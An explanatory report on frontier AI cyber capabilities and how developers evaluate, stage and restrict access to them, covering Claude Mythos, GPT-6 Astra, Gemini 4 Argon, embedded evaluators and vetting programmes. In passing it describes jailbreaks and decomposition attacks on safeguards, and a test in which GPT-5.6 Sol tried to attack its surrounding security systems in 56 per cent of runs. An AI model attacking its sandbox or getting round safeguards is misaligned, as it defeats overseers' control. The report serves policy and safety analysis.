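The findings were clear enough for officials to act on. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in the same week, the UK government wrote to businesses asking their boards to take responsibility for cybersecurity. That was reasonable, because many companies have weakly defended networks, but it would have been harder to justify with Anthropic's announcement alone.

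### The critics' case

Six days after the launch, the security blog flyingpenguin set out the objections in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. The post points out that only seven of the system card's 244 pages dealt with hacking, and that those pages gave no count of the unknown flaws the model had found. The count of "thousands" appeared in Anthropic's blog posts. No Project Glasswing partner had publicly confirmed a specific finding.

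Tests on single tasks also showed little difference between models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic acknowledged that the test was too easy to separate the two models. AISI's single-task results had likewise improved less than its results on long attacks. The case for a large jump therefore depended on a few harder tests.

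The post's most effective criticism concerns the Firefox result. Mythos Preview produced the 181 exploits in 250 attempts, working on flaws that Opus 4.6 had discovered and Mozilla had already fixed. The test used a version of the software without the browser's normal defences. Almost every success used the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do with a typical flaw. It still shows an important improvement, because Opus 4.6 had almost always failed on the same set of flaws, and an attacker needs only one working exploit.

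The post also describes an experiment in which AISLE, an AI-security startup, tested small open-weights models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens to run. If cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would do little good.

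AISLE, however, gave its models the relevant code. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, mostly because Anthropic didn't know where to look. The single run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. An attacker without AISLE's hint could run a cheap model on every file, but would then have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

A later experiment by Anthropic suggests that hints can help a model find many more bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the source code alone. When the researchers also told it the rule, it found 20. Without the hint, newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude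 Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the newer models recalled many of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found none, one and five respectively. The experiment tested different models and a different kind of flaw from AISLE's, and Anthropic ran it on its own products. But it supports the view that recognising a flaw with help is much easier than finding it alone.

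The objection about confirmation has weakened over time. The developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which both publish their code, had already fixed some of the flaws by the launch. By November, according to Anthropic, outside firms had confirmed most of the Claude findings they had reviewed. The critics were right that the public could verify little of this in April and that Anthropic's headline figures went beyond its published evidence, but they were probably wrong that the capability was mostly marketing.

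### Who controls the findings

An outside test persuades people only if they believe the evaluator was free to publish a different result. Evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes a report can deny them access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

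Written terms often favour the developer. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 test before METR gave final approval. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

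An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated inside OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

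Payment creates another conflict. METR wasn't paid for its work on Opus 5.5, which avoids the problem but means the money has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies were already business partners, and Anthropic's announcement of that partnership describes a joint product built around its programming tool, Claude Code. In September, evaluators published an open letter, now signed by more than 200 researchers, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. They also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

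### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who can read internal messages and question staff can investigate things that testing the finished model would not reveal, such as whether the company ignored a warning during training.

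The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

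#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first agreement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic feared leaks of the designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

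Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Less established evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report.

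METR published its first results on 5 November. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the main report, the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's promise. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Rapid acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning.

The agreement did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

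However, readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed what was missing and said that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other AI developers, so in this case commercial secrecy limited public verification more than any fear of misuse did.

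#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took two months to sign agreements. During that time, in October, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators, who depend on such conversations.

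On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it is offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

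These terms fall short of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can choose which staff they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they cannot read messages on the company's internal messaging system and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

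Apollo's agreement handles unwelcome findings more carefully. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

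thezvi also reports that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release them.

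## Releasing a model in stages

Outside evaluators examine a model for days or weeks, and a few specialists can't imitate the thousands of people who would use it after release. A developer can release the model to successively larger groups, observe how they use it, and decide at each stage whether to expand access further.

### Size, users and functions

The meaning of staged release has changed since OpenAI used the term for GPT-2 in 2019. The company published that model's weights in four sizes, starting with the smallest. Most leading models now stay on their developers' servers, and *Staged release*, an online post about what AI companies should do, says the term has no precise definition for such models. It suggests that a company might first release a weaker version, admit only a few users, or leave out some functions.

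A developer that releases a smaller version first hopes to learn what people do with it and to prepare defences, such as software that recognises the model's output. It then has to guess how far the findings apply to larger versions. If a small model writes malware too clumsy to use, criminals may ignore it, but that is weak evidence about how they would treat a larger model that writes good malware. If the developer publishes the weights, it can cancel later releases but can't undo earlier ones.

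A developer that starts with a few users gives them the full model and watches how they use it, which jailbreaks they find and how often the safeguards block legitimate work. With few enough users, staff can read every conversation that the monitoring system flags. The developer can close these users' accounts at any time, though it cannot take back a working exploit a user has already obtained. Closing accounts also becomes commercially harder once customers have built products on the model.

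Restricting functions lets many people use the model for ordinary work while the developer checks that its safeguards hold, before it enables anything riskier. This step is the easiest to reverse, since the developer can switch a function off on its own servers. Some functions are easier to separate than others. Fine-tuning is a distinct service, so a company can choose not to offer it at first, as the post recommends. The post also suggests withholding powerful scaffolding, but users can often build their own. A reply to the post proposes rate limits, monitoring and terms of service as partial remedies. Exploit development is even harder to separate, because a model reviewing code for a defender looks for the same flaws that an attacker wants to find. The developer has to rely on classifiers and refusals to separate defensive use from attacks.

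The post gives two reasons to doubt that staging adds much: new models rarely improve greatly on what is already available, and a company with thorough tests, robust safeguards and good monitoring would have little left to learn from a slow release. But its author thought that no company did all of this very well, and expected staging to matter more once small improvements could enable catastrophic misuse. Cybersecurity now looks close to that point, as OpenAI rates its newest models Critical in that area.

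### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and said it would not publish the full model at first, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI's report, quoted in *Staged release*, gives the release schedule that followed. "Parameters" is another name for weights.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
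| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

With the sample outputs, researchers could train detectors on the largest model's text and study its biases six months before OpenAI let them run the model.

OpenAI and its partners used the intervals between GPT-2 releases to measure several risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was twice the size of the 774-million-parameter version, but its text was only slightly more credible, which was a good argument for releasing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing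 and found that it could produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could have detected little, because people who downloaded the smaller models ran them on their own machines. The company had to look for machine-written text in public, and text that passed as human writing was the least likely to be noticed.

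While OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, other people were reproducing it or building similar models. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane finds that staged release depended on coordination among developers. OpenAI had published its method, and under the norms of AI research it had no right to stop others from using it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish the result, but changed his mind after discussions that included OpenAI staff. Another group trained a similar model to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it.

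In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to counter machine-written text. Anyone could now download a model similar to the one OpenAI would withhold for at least two more months.

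GPT-2's staged release is good evidence that a developer's schedule controls only its own model, but it offers little evidence that staging prevents harm. Although the misuse that OpenAI feared did not visibly appear, nobody knows whether it would have if the company had published everything in February 2019, and GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage.

Copying a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so fewer developers have to hold back for a staged release to work. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat" when discussing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. But the few developers that can afford it are direct competitors, and open-weights models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a schedule as long as GPT-2's would probably outlast the developer's lead. Most leading companies also now keep their weights private, so they can reverse a step if something goes wrong.

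### The rollouts of autumn 2026

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by user and by function. On 3 September, it gave the model to a limited number of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that people on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan would not get access. OpenAI has since opened Astra to ChatGPT Work and Codex users and to developers through its API.

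Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model most customers received could review code for security, but that OpenAI blocked more advanced work such as creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a version that could do this work to a small group of "alpha testers". It said that users of Daybreak Blue, the part of the programme for defenders, would get access next, but its announcement gave no date and no condition that the testers' results had to meet first.

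OpenAI also started with stricter safeguards than it intended to keep. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When a monitor flags something Astra is about to do as possibly unauthorised, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. The company planned to adjust the safeguards as it learned from these interruptions. An early stage is useful for this because false alarms are frequent and the affected users complain.

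Google began with a longer restricted stage for Gemini 4 Argon. When it announced the model on 30 September, it withheld Argon from the public "for now", as an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), put it. Only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use the model. Fairwind vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners in the programme, which was already offering them an earlier cybersecurity model.

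Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans. By mid-October, an individual in the US could use it for $20 a month, the price of Pro according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, but free users still had to wait. Google used the two weeks to further test the model's safeguards, according to a Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. A version with looser limits on cybersecurity work remained available only through Fairwind, which Google was opening to hundreds more partners.

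Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that early access gives defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies a "critical head start". A two-week delay is long enough to use a new model to find flaws, but many organisations need longer to test and install the fixes. Restricting the public version's functions probably helps defenders more than the delay does, because Fairwind members keep the more useful version for as long as the public one reliably refuses to help attackers.

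OpenAI soon released models without an early stage for selected users. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work at a quarter of its price. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both were available that day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers and through the API. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI had given its first Critical model to selected organisations about eleven weeks earlier.

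There is a reasonable case for that decision. OpenAI had already watched customers use a model with the same cyber rating, and InfoCity says it extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for the new models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 5.2 points more than the first Astra, but at less than a third of the cost, which could help attackers too. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level in AI self-improvement. A trial with selected customers might not have revealed much about that risk, which arises mainly when the company's own researchers use the model.

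OpenAI has moved its most powerful cyber functions into a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered first to some customers in Daybreak Red, the part of its programme for simulated attacks. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the first Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Google's separate version of Argon plays a similar role. Neither company shows clear signs of preparing to give these models to everyone, so what began as a stage in a release is starting to look like a lasting division between ordinary and vetted users.

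### What a quiet stage proves

Suppose that a developer's first stage covers 10,000 sessions and its staff find no serious misuse. If misuse occurs independently in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. For a rate of 3 in 10,000, this is

0.9997<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

If a stage of 10,000 trials produces no cases, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time. This follows the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event.

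A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 3,000 cases of serious misuse in ten million sessions. The developer would need about 30 million sessions without serious misuse to show with the same confidence that ten million sessions would produce no more than one case on average. That is three times as many sessions as in the release it is trying to assess.

A small stage is much better at revealing common problems than rare ones.

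| True rate of a problem | Chance that 10,000 sessions reveal it | Expected cases in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Most product faults and false alarms belong near the top of the table, and attempts to build a weapon near the bottom, where even one success could matter more than thousands of minor abuses.

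The calculation also assumes that staff notice every case. If they detect only a fraction *d* of serious misuse, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). If they detect one case in ten, 10,000 sessions with no detected misuse are compatible with as many as 3 cases per 1,000 sessions, or 30,000 in ten million. A developer can estimate *d* by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many the monitors catch, though real attackers may hide better than testers do. *d* was probably close to zero for downloaded copies of the GPT-2 weights.

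Early users may also be better behaved than later ones. A developer that selects them for trustworthiness intends this, but the better its vetting works, the less their good behaviour reveals about everyone else. If later users misuse the model 20 times as often, an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the first group's misuse rate becomes 6 in 1,000 for the second. The developer cannot measure that multiplier until the later users arrive.

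Sessions are not independent either, because one malicious customer may run hundreds of them. Suppose the 10,000 sessions come from 650 organisations, roughly the size of Fairwind. If none of them misuses the model, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 200 similar organisations would. That would still allow for about 460 misusers among 100,000 business customers. Misuse may also become more common over time, since a jailbreak one person discovers can spread to thousands within days.

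The number of trials matters just as much for claims about the model's own behaviour. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. If Astra had behaved like its predecessor, the chance of ten tests in a row without an attempted attack would have been about 1 in 3,700. Even a short series of clean tests would therefore be strong evidence of an improvement, but only weak evidence that the behaviour had disappeared. Fifty clean tests are compatible with a rate of nearly 6 per cent, and 5,000 with a rate of 0.06 per cent.

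One detected case in 10,000 sessions raises the upper limit on the rate only from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000. But investigating that case may reveal a jailbreak that anyone could copy, which would be reason enough to stop the rollout whatever the rate. A developer therefore learns more from investigating the incidents in a stage than from counting the sessions without one.

### Stages as a marketing schedule

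Critics can fairly object that a staged release looks much like an ordinary product launch. A company says its new model is almost too powerful to sell, lets a few prestigious customers try it, and then opens it to anyone who pays. Limited access attracts attention at each step, and the company can describe the process as caution.

The 2026 rollouts give this objection some support. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that Google had named the first groups for Argon's wider release in advance. Google defined those groups by what they paid, and it offered developers half-price access until 30 November. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep the strongest functions scarce. On 3 September,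 when only selected organisations could use Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already called it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

Commercial pressure can also shorten a stage. Within hours of Astra's launch, subscribers who had expected immediate access were complaining, and Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" and promised to get Astra "in everyone's hands as quickly as we can", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. If security staff had found a worrying pattern that week, they would have had to ask for a delay just after their chief executive had apologised for one.

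The stages may still have served a safety purpose. Google says it tested safeguards during its two weeks, and charging for access creates a payment record, which makes it a little harder for a banned user to return under another name. But customers and officials who see only the dates cannot tell whether a company moved to the next stage because of what it had learned or because it had already scheduled the launch.

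Before the first stage, the developer would state in writing how many sessions and separate users it needs, what share of planted attacks its monitors must catch, which kinds of incident would stop the rollout, and who decides whether to move to the next stage. For example, it might require 100,000 sessions from at least 2,000 organisations, detection of 90 per cent of planted attacks, and a fix for every jailbreak that worked on the most dangerous requests. If a stage met those conditions with no detected misuse, the developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of misuse was below about 3.3 in 100,000 sessions for users like the early ones. The figures would be partly arbitrary, but setting them in advance would stop the developer from deciding afterwards that whatever it had observed was enough.

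Such conditions would not remove the commercial pressure. A company could set them so low that any launch would pass, or waive them when a rival released a better model. But if it published them first, outsiders could criticise weak conditions before the rollout began and would notice when the company ignored one. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published such conditions for its autumn releases.

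## Restricting access to vetted users

A staged release normally ends with a model that anyone can use, but under restricted access the developer may limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users indefinitely. This is possible because, as Shevlane points out, software is both information and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

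The developer needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as refusals, and others are procedures, such as checking customers before opening their accounts. Procedures can enforce distinctions that are hard to train into a model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or simply turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis.

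Controls on use do little if users can remove them, so the developer also has to stop people from modifying or reproducing the model. It can vet requests for fine-tuning, and it can limit the number of queries so that nobody collects enough answers to train a copy.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects restricted access to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that controls the interface can at least withdraw the model or limit what it does.

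### From application to revocation

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a current example of restricted access, relaxes the safeguards on Claude models for security professionals whose legitimate work those safeguards would block.

Anthropic allows members to work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, and to look for flaws in other companies' products under those companies' bug bounty rules. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic forbids everyone from using Claude for certain activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

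Anthropic then checks the applicants. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses, have to prove more. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and must show professional certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

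A genuine organisation can still fail vetting. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers whether someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to share it. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Successful applicants join one of three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
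|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

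The tiers limit the risk Anthropic takes with each approval. A hospital's security team can get help analysing malware without also getting help writing exploits. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so the safeguards on biology stay in place for every member.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, and people review the activity that its automated systems flag. This monitoring partly replaces blocking, so the filters interrupt approved users less often. Monitoring is better at catching a break-in that takes many steps than a single dangerous answer, which the user may have read before anyone reviews it.

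A developer can also give customers a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that business customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This protection depends on customers scanning only their own code, because an attacker who scanned somebody else's program would still learn where its flaws were.

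Finally, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, at its sole discretion.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company launched the programme on 7 April with twelve named organisations: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

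Anthropic expected the partners to look for flaws in their own software, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

By June, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Even if they had used all the credits by then, they would have used less than $10,000 in credits per flaw, in addition to their own staff costs. The total includes flaws whether or not they had been fixed, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

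On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

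Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A company cannot choose that many users by hand in that time, which is a strong argument for an application process. Anthropic is now moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

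### OpenAI's cyber programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relied on identity checks from its launch in February 2026, letting people verify themselves with a photo of a government ID. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests.

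OpenAI argued that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that companies should instead use objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list. But Willison (2026) noted that people who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application form, so the two companies' approaches were more similar than they first appeared.

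In August, OpenAI split its programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered a set of advanced requests, such as ones for getting past a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
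| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the external filters, but this made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused them. OpenAI had to train a model that refused less, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, still did better on the standard version of ExploitBench and wrote better reports of flaws. The public model therefore has much of the same ability, and an attacker who could overcome its refusals would have less need to pass the vetting.

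Individual researchers can no longer get OpenAI's strongest general model with fewer refusals by verifying their identity. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. Blue still reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but it leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users need Red approval to relax those safeguards, and a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

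Government defenders have used these tools to find real software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA identified four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all of which now have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. A wider European review used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects. The maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws it found and confirmed 95 per cent of them.

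### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI vets institutions before giving them access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that helps with tasks such as genetic analysis, planning experiments and working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the model's first users in April 2026.

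The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that applicants for access to the model must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure systems. OpenAI at first accepted only businesses in the US. It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

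This design relies on checks that already exist, since a drug company knows its staff, controls its laboratories and has a lot to lose from a scandal. But OpenAI has to trust the company to supervise its own scientists, and the design excludes competent biologists who work outside such institutions. Those biologists can still use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases.

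### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company announced an earlier version of Fable, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 blocked cyber work that could serve both attack and defence, while its counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, lifted some of those blocks. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models, and the company has since resumed selling them.

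Anthropic sells the same model to ordinary and vetted customers, with looser safeguards for the vetted ones. This lets it test a single set of weights and relax the safeguards for a newly approved customer without further training. Ordinary customers also get the full benefit of a new model for work that the safeguards don't affect.

The drawback is that everyone with a Fable account is using a model that could do what Mythos does. Vetting keeps attackers out of Mythos, but only Fable's safeguards prevent them from getting the same help from Fable, so anyone who can jailbreak its cyber safeguards has no reason to apply for Mythos. Under Glasswing, the public had no access to Mythos Preview, so an attacker had to get into a partner's account or steal the weights.

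### Asking for permission only when it matters

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system in which developers check a user's credentials only when that user requests something dangerous, which could spare most users from vetting.

1. The developer lists categories of risky content, such as parts of pathogen biology, and gives each a risk level.
2. It decides what proof each category requires.
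3. A classifier examines each answer that the model produces and checks whether it belongs to one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. It then shows the answer or asks the user to complete the verification.

For example, someone who asks a detailed question about a virus's surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate, while someone who asks how vaccines work would not be asked for any credentials. According to the proposal, this would prevent some dangerous answers and reduce needless refusals, because a model could help a verified virologist with questions it now declines.

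Restricting access to vetted users would also make decomposition attacks harder. In these attacks, someone splits a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. If the system refuses borderline questions by default, the attacker needs a real credential rather than clever wording. But this works only if the restricted categories cover the individual questions. Categories that are too narrow would let an attacker collect all the pieces without showing a credential, while overly broad ones would require biology students to have credentials for ordinary homework.

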